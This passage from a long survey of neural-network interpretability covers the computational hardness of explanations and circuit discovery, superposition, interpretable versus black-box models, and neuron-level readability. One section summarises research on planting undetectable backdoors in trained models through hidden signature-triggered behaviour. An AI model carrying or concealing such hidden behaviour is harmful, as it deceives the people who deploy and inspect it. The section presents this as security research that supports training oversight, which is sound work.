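| Do these particular inputs guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
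| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

If P ≠ NP, no entry marked hard has a polynomial-time method. The entry marked harder still would probably stay hard even with instant answers to NP problems. The last question is easier for linear models than the table suggests, because a fast algorithm can closely approximate the count. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can do this for networks.

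In a linear model, the smallest change that flips the output is easy to find because each input adds to the total separately. Suppose a model has weights 3, 2, 1 and 1, outputs yes when the total is at least 4, and receives four inputs that are all 1. The total is 7. Switching off the input with the largest weight leaves 4, which is still a yes, and switching off the next leaves 2, which is a no. The smallest change therefore involves two inputs. Switching off the most important inputs first always finds the smallest change in a linear model.

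For networks, the proof translates a known hard problem into a question about a network. The problem is to post guards at as few junctions on a road map as possible so that every road has a guard on at least one end. The corresponding network has one input per junction, which is 1 if the junction has a guard and 0 otherwise, and one neuron per road. The neuron for a road between junctions a and b computes ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 1 if neither end has a guard and 0 otherwise. The network outputs yes when all these neurons are 0. With no guards posted, it outputs no, and the smallest change to the input that turns this into a yes is the smallest set of guards that covers every road. A fast method for finding smallest changes for networks would therefore also solve the guard problem quickly, and that problem is NP-complete.

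But this network isn't opaque in any ordinary sense. Every neuron has a plain meaning, and a reader can learn why the output is no by listing the unwatched roads. One demanding question about the network is hard to answer. The decision-tree column is similar. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a tree's decision is NP-complete, but the inputs tested along the path through the tree already guarantee it, perhaps with a few more than necessary. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, and they note that the ranking of models depends on the questions asked. Their results are also for the worst case, meaning that no fast method handles every network, though a particular trained network may be much easier.

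A finer analysis by the same researchers suggests that depth makes explanation harder. For networks whose weights have limited precision, finding the smallest change is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6. This result requires a separate assumption that the classes in a certain hierarchy of problems are all different.

### Finding circuits

Questions about a network's inner workings are no easier. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied the search for circuits in layered neural networks. Their simplest target is a sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that still gives the network's output when all the others are removed. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete, like the hardest entry in the table, if the same circuit must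 work for every input. A circuit that passes every test on a data set may still fail on other inputs, and checking for this is hard in general. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) similarly compares explaining one decision with explaining a whole model, for trees, linear models and networks.

An NP-complete problem is sometimes manageable when its difficulty comes from one quantity that stays small in practice. Adolfi and colleagues checked whether few layers, few inputs, small weights or a small circuit would make finding circuits manageable, and none of these did. Even a small circuit can be hard to find in a wide network, because there are about 3 × 10^33 ways to choose 10 neurons out of 10,000. Finding a circuit close to the smallest is also hard, under each definition of "close" that they tried.

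An easier goal is to find a working circuit and one neuron that it needs. If neurons are removed one at a time in a fixed order until the output first changes, the neurons left just before that point form a working circuit, and the neuron whose removal changed the output is one that the circuit needs. If an empty network's output differs from the original, repeated halving can find a point where removing one more neuron changes the output, in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit may include many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think that common automated methods succeed mostly at finding circuits of this kind, which would explain why different methods so often disagree.

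They also found a case where keeping one quantity small does make the search feasible. The task is to test whether a behaviour would survive the loss of any few neurons from a chosen group. The time needed grows steeply with the size of the group but only modestly with the size of the network. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, which a computer can try one by one. Developers could therefore try to build networks in which the relevant group is always small. Adolfi and colleagues allow that ordinary training might happen to produce networks that are easy to search, but they think the evidence so far is against it.

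The assumptions behind these results are not equally secure. The NP-hardness results need only P ≠ NP. The results about small circuits and few layers need the stronger assumption that certain problems stay hard even when the quantity in question is small. The exponential time hypothesis was a good argument for that assumption. According to the hypothesis, 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a long list of logical conditions with three parts each, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*.

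The refutation removed the support for hardness results that rested directly on the hypothesis, but it didn't affect the NP-hardness results. It also removed the best argument for the assumption about small quantities, though it doesn't show that the assumption is false. Large explanation problems did not become practical. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time for n variables as roughly exp(n/√log n). For a million variables, ignoring constants, the exponent is still about a quarter of n.

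Almost all of this theory concerns people who must search a finished network for an explanation. A developer who designs a network to be explainable may not have to search. Recovering two large prime numbers from their product is hard, but whoever chose the primes already knows them. Similarly, a training method that deliberately builds a circuit could output it along with the model. The reader would then only have to check the circuit, which takes one run for a single input.

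Claims about every possible input are harder to verify. The table shows that, for a network, even checking whether a given set of inputs guarantees a decision is computationally hard. To build in interpretability, designers would have to choose architectures that make such checks easy, such as trees, or settle for explanations of individual outputs.

### Behaviour hidden on purpose

Someone might also make a network hard to inspect on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a buyer who pays an outside firm to train a model. The firm could return a network that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but changes its answer when an input carries a signal that only the firm can produce. They proved that the firm can do this to any model so that a buyer who can only run the network cannot efficiently detect the change.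 For some restricted networks, whose first layer has random, untrained weights, the buyer cannot detect the change even by examining every weight.

The proofs build on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. They assume that standard cryptography is secure, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP because cryptography needs problems that are hard in nearly every case, not just in the worst case.

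Goldwasser and colleagues show that some networks resist every efficient test, which rules out any general method for certifying an arbitrary network by running it. This does not imply that useful networks must be opaque, because in their construction a firm starts with an ordinary network and adds hidden behaviour to it before supplying it to a buyer. The original network would do the buyer's work equally well, so the opacity adds nothing to performance. To show that opacity is inherent, one would need the much stronger claim that every sufficiently powerful network has hidden behaviour of this kind, and nobody has derived that from their theorem.

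The result strengthens the case for controlling how a model is trained. In the restricted networks, the firm hides the change in weights that are supposed to be random. A buyer who supplied those weights would prevent this, and would gain an assurance that no later inspection of the weights could give.

### What giving up superposition would cost

Unlike a planted backdoor, superposition helps performance, and how much performance a developer loses by removing it depends on how many features it lets a network use. A network can store many features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space of d dimensions grows exponentially with d, but it can compute with fewer. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) credits two computer scientists, Adler and Shavit, with matching upper and lower bounds on the number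 of features a network can compute with. The bounds suggest that the best dense layers of neurons (layers in which every connection is available) can compute with up to about d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A counting argument shows where d² comes from. Suppose a layer has to rearrange m features into some chosen order. Specifying one of the m! possible orders takes about m log₂ m bits. A layer that connects d numbers to d numbers has d² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can hold at most a fixed multiple of d² bits. With d = 1,000 and eight bits per weight, the layer holds 8 million bits, enough to specify an order for about 460,000 features. No layer of that size can do better at this task, however it is trained. Showing that a network can reach this limit takes a separate construction.

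Without superposition, the same layer would have room for only 1,000 features. A developer could fit all 460,000 by widening the layer to one neuron per feature, but a dense layer that wide would have about 200 billion weights instead of a million.

But nearly all of those weights would be zero. Rearranging 460,000 features needs only 460,000 connections, one for each. Recording where each connection goes takes about 19 bits, or less than 9 million bits in total, compared with the 8 million that the narrow layer used. So for this task the readable network needs hardly more information than the unreadable one. It needs more computing time because present-day chips multiply small dense matrices much faster than huge matrices that are mostly zero, and because training has to find the right few connections. The capacity theorem therefore shows that a network of fixed width has to sacrifice ability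 to become readable, but not that every network does.

A developer can also keep the overlap and control it. Mack and colleagues trained networks that repeatedly pass the hidden state through a layer where only a few of a very large number of features can be active at once. A formula fixes each feature's direction in advance. They prove that the false signal between any two features is at most 2/√d + 1/d, or about 0.045 when d is 2,048. It was 0.5 in the triangle of three features in two dimensions.

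This arrangement still takes more data and computation to train. A network of this kind with 1.3 billion parameters needed 20 billion tokens of text to reach about the same loss that an ordinary network reached with 3 billion tokens. Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much computation in total as it does for an ordinary network of similar capability. They cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for networks whose weights are mostly zero. No theorem establishes either figure as a minimum, so better training methods or chips designed for sparse matrices could lower both.

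## Comparisons of simple and black-box prediction models

The theorems on explanation show that some questions about a network are hard to answer, but not how much accuracy a simpler model would lose. The oldest evidence on that loss comes from tabular data, such as a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and columns for age, weight and blood pressure. Researchers have long compared simple models of such data with black boxes, models that people cannot follow because they are too complicated or kept secret by their owners. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand found in the 2000s that simple models often had over 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets.

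### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use models that are understandable in themselves for decisions such as bail or medical treatment. She mainly objects to fitting a second, simpler model that imitates a black box and calling it an explanation. If the simpler model matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box, but if it matches only 90 percent of the time, it is wrong about the black box the other 10 percent.

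A simple model that matches a black box's predictions may still give the wrong reasons for them. Many US courts use COMPAS, a secret formula that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that ignores it.

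Her dilemma holds for a second model meant to reproduce the whole black box, but many explanations are narrower. Someone who changes one input and reruns the model learns something true about that decision without building a replacement for the model.

Rudin's recommendation also depends on how accurate the understandable models are. If they were much worse, a hospital might reasonably prefer a black box with imperfect explanations. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and says that for tables with meaningful columns, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones. She criticizes a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The chart has no units on its axes and no data behind it.

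### COMPAS and a three-rule list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested a simple model against COMPAS on the records of 6,907 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. Their program, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules that minimizes

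share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

This has the same form as the total loss that Madsen and colleagues use, with the length of the list as the interpretability loss. Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005, so adding a rule is worthwhile only if it removes errors on at least 0.5 percent of the training records, or about 31 people. A typical list predicts a new charge if the defendant

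- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences,

and otherwise predicts none.

Researchers trained CORELS rule lists on nine tenths of the records and tested them on the rest, repeating this ten times. The rule lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The standard deviations between tests were 1.8 and 1.9 points. An even shorter list that used only age and prior offences did about as well. Finding the best list is computationally hard in the worst case, but here CORELS took about a minute to prove that no other list built from its 122 candidate conditions had a better training score.

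The short list of rules also leaves less room for clerical error. If clerks make a mistake in 1 percent of answers, about 73 percent of 130-question forms will contain at least one error. Both models also wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. A possible reason is visible in the rules, which count prior offences. Black defendants in these data had 4.4 on average, and white defendants had 2.6. Because people can read the rules, they can debate whether a court should count prior offences.

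But the comparison with COMPAS tells us little about whether complexity improves accuracy. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows only that secrecy and a long questionnaire did not improve accuracy. Better evidence comes from Angelino and colleagues, who found no significant difference in accuracy between their lists and eight other algorithms, including random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Even so, all of these models were wrong about roughly a third of the defendants. If the recorded facts are only weakly related to reoffending, a complex model cannot predict it much better than a simple one.

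### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin uses the Rashomon set to explain why simple models often succeed. This set contains every model whose loss on the training data is within a small tolerance of the best model's loss. If the set is large, she argues, it probably contains a model that people can understand.

Suppose 800 people fall into eight groups of 100, according to which of three risk factors they have. A model must predict yes or no for whether people in each group will reoffend, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible models. Among people with no risk factors, 20 reoffend, and among people with all three, 80 do. In the other six groups, about half reoffend: 51 people in three of the groups and 49 in the other three, with no pattern to which is which.

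The best model predicts the majority outcome in every group and makes 20 + 20 + 6 × 49 = 334 errors. Reversing its prediction for an uncertain group adds two errors, so reversing all six adds 12, or 1.5 percentage points. Reversing its prediction for either clear group adds 60 errors, or 7.5 points. With a tolerance of two points, the Rashomon set therefore consists of the 2^6 = 64 models that predict the majority outcome in both clear groups, a quarter of all the models. One of them is "predict yes if the first risk factor is present", which is much easier to remember than the best model, whose predictions follow no pattern.

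Suppose instead that every group is predictable, with 80 people reoffending in each group with an odd number of risk factors and 20 in each group with an even number. The best model now makes 160 errors and every other model makes at least 60 more, so the Rashomon set has only one member. Any rule based on a single risk factor misclassifies half the people. In the first case, the simple rule was in the Rashomon set because the data were noisy.

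*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) makes the argument precise. If 1 percent of 100,000 possible models are good, meaning within the tolerance, and the simple models are a random sample of the 100,000, then 526 simple models will include a good one with a probability of more than 99 percent. The probability that all 526 miss is about 0.99^526, or 0.005. If 0.1 percent of the models are good, reaching a probability above 99 percent takes 5,156 simple models.

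Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not really a random sample. Another of their theorems instead assumes that a small change to a model changes its loss only slightly, and that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. Under these assumptions, a large enough Rashomon set contains many simple models. They admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about nearby simple models, which comes close to assuming that simple models can imitate the good complex ones.

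*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb that if very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, the Rashomon set is probably large. The recidivism data fit this description. However, the equally accurate models in a large set may give different reasons for the same decision, although a shared list of concepts might reduce the disagreement.

### When interpretability must cost accuracy

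*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats interpretability as a restriction on the models that a learning method may choose. The paper does not specify which models are interpretable, so its conclusions hold for any definition that makes interpretable models a subset of the available models. The best model in the subset can't be more accurate than the best model overall. But a learning method has limited data and seldom finds the best model, so its error has two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model it could have chosen, and the estimation error is how much worse its actual choice is.

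For example, suppose the best unrestricted model is wrong on 10 percent of new cases and the best interpretable one on 13 percent. With little data, the unrestricted method may fit accidental patterns and produce a model with an error rate of 18 percent, 8 points above its best. The restricted method chooses among fewer models, so it might produce one with an error rate of 15 percent, 2 points above its best. In this case, requiring interpretability improves accuracy. As the amount of data grows, both gaps shrink towards zero, provided the models' flexibility is limited, and the error rates approach 10 and 13 percent. Requiring interpretability therefore must reduce accuracy when data are plentiful and no interpretable model is as good as the best unrestricted one.

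This is compatible with the argument from Rashomon sets. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) explains that accuracy and interpretability trade off only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one, and Semenova and colleagues describe conditions under which it does contain one.

Even when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, finding it may take too long. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss rules of the form "A or B or C", where A, B and C are each a list of conditions that must all hold. Under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time method can always find an accurate rule of this form, even when a perfect one exists. The problem becomes easy if the method may instead return a long list of requirements, each met when at least one of three facts holds. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are 200 possible facts and so 8 million possible requirements. The long list can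 compute the same function as the short rule, but hardly anyone could read it.

### Recent benchmarks

*TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 data sets using the Elo rating system from chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. Linear models reached only 919, even after tuning and combining several versions. The best tuned neural network reached 1,569, and LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, reached 1,532. On the usual Elo scale, the 650-point gap between the network and the linear model means that the network would beat the linear model in about 98 percent of comparisons. Using the best method for each data set would have reduced error by an average of 30.6 percent relative to the linear model and 6.4 percent relative to the network.

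Black boxes have improved further since then. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tabular foundation model from Google Research with about 400 million parameters. It is trained once on artificial tables, then makes predictions for a new table by reading the rows whose answers are known, without further training. Its average error was about 18 percent lower than that of a tuned neural network on data sets where the task is to choose a category, and 4 percent lower where it is to predict a number. At the end of October, *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported a rating of 1,676 for its own foundation model, which placed it only 11th among 99 methods.

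Rudin objects to comparisons on fixed data sets. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on any fixed version of the data. Interpreting the results brought larger gains because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. The most accurate models in the end were simple. This is a good reason to think that benchmarks understate the value of interpretable models. But black boxes can now gain from repeated refinement too. Kong and colleagues had a language model write and test new columns for each data set, which raised their model's rating on classification tasks from 1,769 to 1,941. A program that keeps whatever improves the score might still miss errors in data collection.

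Linear models are also poor representatives of interpretable models. An explainable boosting machine adds up a separate learned curve for each column, sometimes with terms for pairs of columns, so a reader can see on a graph how the predicted risk changes with age. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared one with several black boxes. The explainable model scored 0.8430, and CatBoost, XGBoost, a neural network and a foundation model called TabICL scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. For the 88,413 people in the test, the explainable model took 0.1 seconds and TabICL about 19 minutes. The foundation models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.83 with the explainable model's, so similarly accurate models disagreed about individuals, as expected from a large Rashomon set.

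Other comparisons gave similar but more mixed results. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for formulas were best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at predicting categories. Methods that searched for very small models took much longer to train. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that beat older interpretable models on nearly all of its data sets and came close to the black boxes, though it was sometimes slightly behind XGBoost. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes models that add up separate curves as competitive on tables, particularly small ones, while deep networks generally do better when there is a lot of data. Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis predicts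 this pattern.

Linear models are no longer as accurate as the best black boxes on average. More flexible interpretable models still match the best black boxes on some problems, and trying both is probably the only way to find out which problems those are. Rudin has proposed requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, and this rule would fit the evidence well.

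### Images and language

People give the columns of a table their meanings before training. "More than three prior offences" can serve as a reason because somebody counted the offences. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is like a table row with about 150,000 columns, none of which has a useful meaning by itself. The same pixel may show a bird's throat in one picture and the sky in another. Rudin accepts that a rule using only a few pixels would make no sense. Words mean more than pixels do, but what "it" or "not" contributes depends on the rest of the sentence. A model of images or text has to construct its own intermediate variables, and whether people can understand the model depends largely on those variables.

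For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, it measures how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. These networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes from which researchers derived them. The weighted sum is fully visible, but ordinary network layers compute the similarities, so a reader can see that the network scored the head as similar to a sparrow's head but not why.

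*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) makes a similar change to foundation models for tables, so that each prediction is a weighted average of known answers. If three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first two had the disease, the predicted risk is 80 percent. The models performed as well as existing ones on 55 data sets, but opaque layers still compute the weights.

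The argument from Rashomon sets is much weaker for images and language. The practical sign of a large Rashomon set is that very different algorithms do about equally well, but Rudin herself says that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. According to Gao and colleagues, transparent language models fell behind too. Although there are many good networks of any given size, because rotating a hidden state can leave the loss unchanged, there is little reason to assume that a simple model lies close to each of them.

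Language models learn from so much text that restricting them to readable forms would do little to reduce estimation error. If the best readable model of a given size is worse than the best unreadable one, the difference should appear in the loss. Developers can respond by making the readable model larger, but they cannot learn from comparisons on tabular data how much larger it would have to be.

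## How readable ordinary networks are

Developers train ordinary networks only to perform, so anything people can read in them arose without training for readability. If people can read a lot of an ordinary network, a developer who wants a readable language model has less readability to add than the argument from superposition suggests. If networks become harder to read as they grow, that supports the view that opacity comes with power. In autumn 2026, researchers disagreed about both points.

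Some networks had readable parts long before anyone tried to train for them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that researchers who inspected language networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

### Neurons with several meanings

Other neurons made no obvious sense. In 2020 a group that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata described one such neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition network. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The group called such neurons polysemantic, or having several meanings. The leading explanation became superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions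 by letting them overlap.

If neuron A responds to cats and cars, and neuron B responds to cars and teapots, each looks like a jumble on its own. But a later neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) responds only to cars, since a cat or a teapot alone gives 1 − 1 = 0. ReLU(A − B) responds only to cats, and ReLU(B − A) only to teapots. The two neurons together represent three features, and the network makes a mistake only when a cat and a teapot appear together, which activates the car neuron instead.

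Superposition could turn out to be false as a claim about large networks. If it is true, the things that share a neuron are an arbitrary mixture, because many other mixtures would have worked about as well. Later neurons must also combine A with B to recover the car.

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls two 2023 results that made reading neurons look hopeless. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model out of 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

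### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who accepted superposition mostly gave up on neurons and trained a second network to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder has a long list of entries, usually many more than the hidden state has numbers, and each entry has a direction of its own. It computes an activation for every entry, rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the directions in proportion to their activations, and trains on

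squared error of the rebuilt state + λ × sum of the activations

The second term pushes most activations to zero, so a few entries have to account for each piece of text. A person or a language model then looks at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and labels it, for example as "French" or "legal language". Identifying human factors from data requires a built-in assumption, as the example of the ball's size and brightness showed. The assumption here is that only a few features are present at a time.

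The method can work perfectly in the triangle of three features in two dimensions. If each of the three entries points along a different arrow, a hidden state that contains only the first feature activates only the first entry, which rebuilds the state exactly.

But suppose the first two features often occur together. Their arrows add up to an arrow, also of length one, that points halfway between them. Rebuilding this state from the two separate entries takes an activation of 1 for each, so the penalty is 2λ. A fourth entry pointing in that direction could rebuild it alone for a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours an entry for the combination, even though the network represents two separate features.

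Sparse autoencoders produced results people could read. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes how they split some polysemantic neurons in that network's early layers into cleaner features. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

Closer checks of these entries gave disappointing results. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an entry that researchers thought meant "God" might activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no connection to religion, and attempts to use the entries for tasks such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. Chris Potts of Stanford University notes in *Methodological disaster zone* that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for finding concepts in a model and steering the model with them. Barez and colleagues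 list known failures, including entries that never activate, duplicate one another, or change when training starts from a different random point.

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that random baselines matched trained autoencoders on several measures. The usual summary scores therefore do not establish that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned. Part of the reason may be that passages on the same subject share many words, and even a network with random weights may preserve enough of that structure for an autoencoder to find entries that people can label.

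These failures are weak evidence about whether networks are readable, since the tool may just be poor. They do weaken the case for relying on after-the-fact methods, because a dictionary can produce plausible labels and accurately reconstruct the network's state while having little to do with the network's own computation.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, thinks that he and Olah misread their evidence. In the circuit they used to introduce superposition, a car feature spreads into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought this stored the feature so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata later found that no later neuron uses that combination, so the equivalent of ReLU(A + B − 1) is missing. He knows of no other published circuit that both spreads a feature this way and recovers it.

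He also looked again at the cat and car neuron and noticed that both images contain a V shape. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes push it in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

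Cammarata thinks that most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect a related thing, then something related to that. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron an arbitrary mixture, but each step makes sense to someone watching it happen during training.

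People can find something in common between almost any two things, so a proposed meaning for a neuron is convincing only if it predicts new cases, including cases where the neuron should not fire. The V shape does reasonably well on this test because of the dobermann and the snail. Another of Cammarata's examples is better because it is hard to explain as wishful thinking. He found a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of apparent gibberish in web addresses. The strings were in a standard encoding called Base64, and when he decoded them, they were "pr" words.

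Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable when Cammarata and his colleagues first studied it. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding later architectural improvements that engineers had designed only to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly readable, though the smallest had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car instead of neurons for particular cars. If this holds up, much of InceptionV1's opacity was a side effect of poor design, and fixing the design also improved learning. However, InceptionV1 is tiny by current standards and only classifies images.

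### How many neurons have one meaning

For language models, Cammarata gives a rough estimate of how many jobs neurons have in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model computes two weighted sums. It passes the first through a function that brings negative numbers close to zero, then multiplies the result by the second. Because the second sum can be negative, the neuron's output can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. Cammarata counts these two ends, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7 percent have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He says they found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

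The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the rise from 1.7 percent to 90 percent is not a like-for-like improvement. The two figures are for different models and count different things. A closer comparison comes from Hindustan Times, which reports that Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and judged that about 70 percent had one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is about 4 points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The network had not changed, so the entire rise from 1.7 to 70 percent must come from better tools, a more lenient standard, or both.

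Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata largely accepts that the figure depends on what counts as a single meaning, mainly because of weak activations. A neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, and whether these are one topic or three is a matter of judgment. When he considers only strong activations, about 97 percent of the poles he has examined closely are free of arbitrary mixtures, but those samples are small. He included the number mainly because early reviewers wanted one, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

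Potts objected that the essay lacked a rigorous evaluation. Goodfire partly supplied one in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on every run, which raised the loss by 2.9 percent. So someone studying the model can mostly ignore the weak activations that make it so hard to say what a neuron means, at least if nothing important was lost with them. The loss might well include some of the edge cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

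Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. A language model that saw only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's activations token by token where the neuron fired strongly. When the researchers removed a neuron, substituting the simulated activations undid 73 percent of the damage that such a substitution could undo. Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

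The last test is the most impressive because a description that merely sounded right would probably fail it. The 95 percent figure is less useful for neurons that seldom fire. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the language model is right 95 percent of the time both when the neuron fires and when it does not. Out of 100,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag about 5,000 others. Tigges and colleagues say that most neurons have a single computational role, or one that matters far more than any other, but that some are genuinely polysemantic.

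Other researchers reached a similar conclusion by studying how neurons affect the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that fires for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from the texts that activate it, but in both cases it raises the model's score for "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap, who are at Anthropic, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This suggests that part of the earlier pessimism came from looking only at neurons' inputs.

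### What happens as networks grow

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured how neurons change with model size in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. For language, they ran about 10 million tokens of text through pairs of models that different organisations had trained, and calculated how closely each neuron's activation in one model correlated with that of each neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match, which they call Rosetta neurons, if each was the other's closest counterpart. A neuron that appears in two separate training runs probably tracks something in the data rather than an accident of one run. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number did not grow with size.

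In trained networks, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The largest language models had 2 million neurons, about 50 times as many as the smallest, which had 40,000. By this rule, the largest would have only 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, so the Rosetta share of all neurons would be between a seventh and a third of what it was in the smallest.

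The Rosetta neurons became more selective as models grew, and the others did not. In the language models, a neuron counted as selective if its output favoured a small set of tokens. For the vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. In larger models, a higher proportion of Rosetta neurons passed this test and a lower proportion of the others did. One Rosetta neuron picked out the JavaScript from a mixed collection of code almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron that fired on JavaScript scored 0.09.

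Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for a limited budget of clean representation. The budget is proportional to the number of neurons, and features differ greatly in how much they help prediction. Making a blurred feature clearer is worth a lot, while making a clear one clearer still is worth less. In the best allocation, the feature ranked r in importance has clarity

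s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

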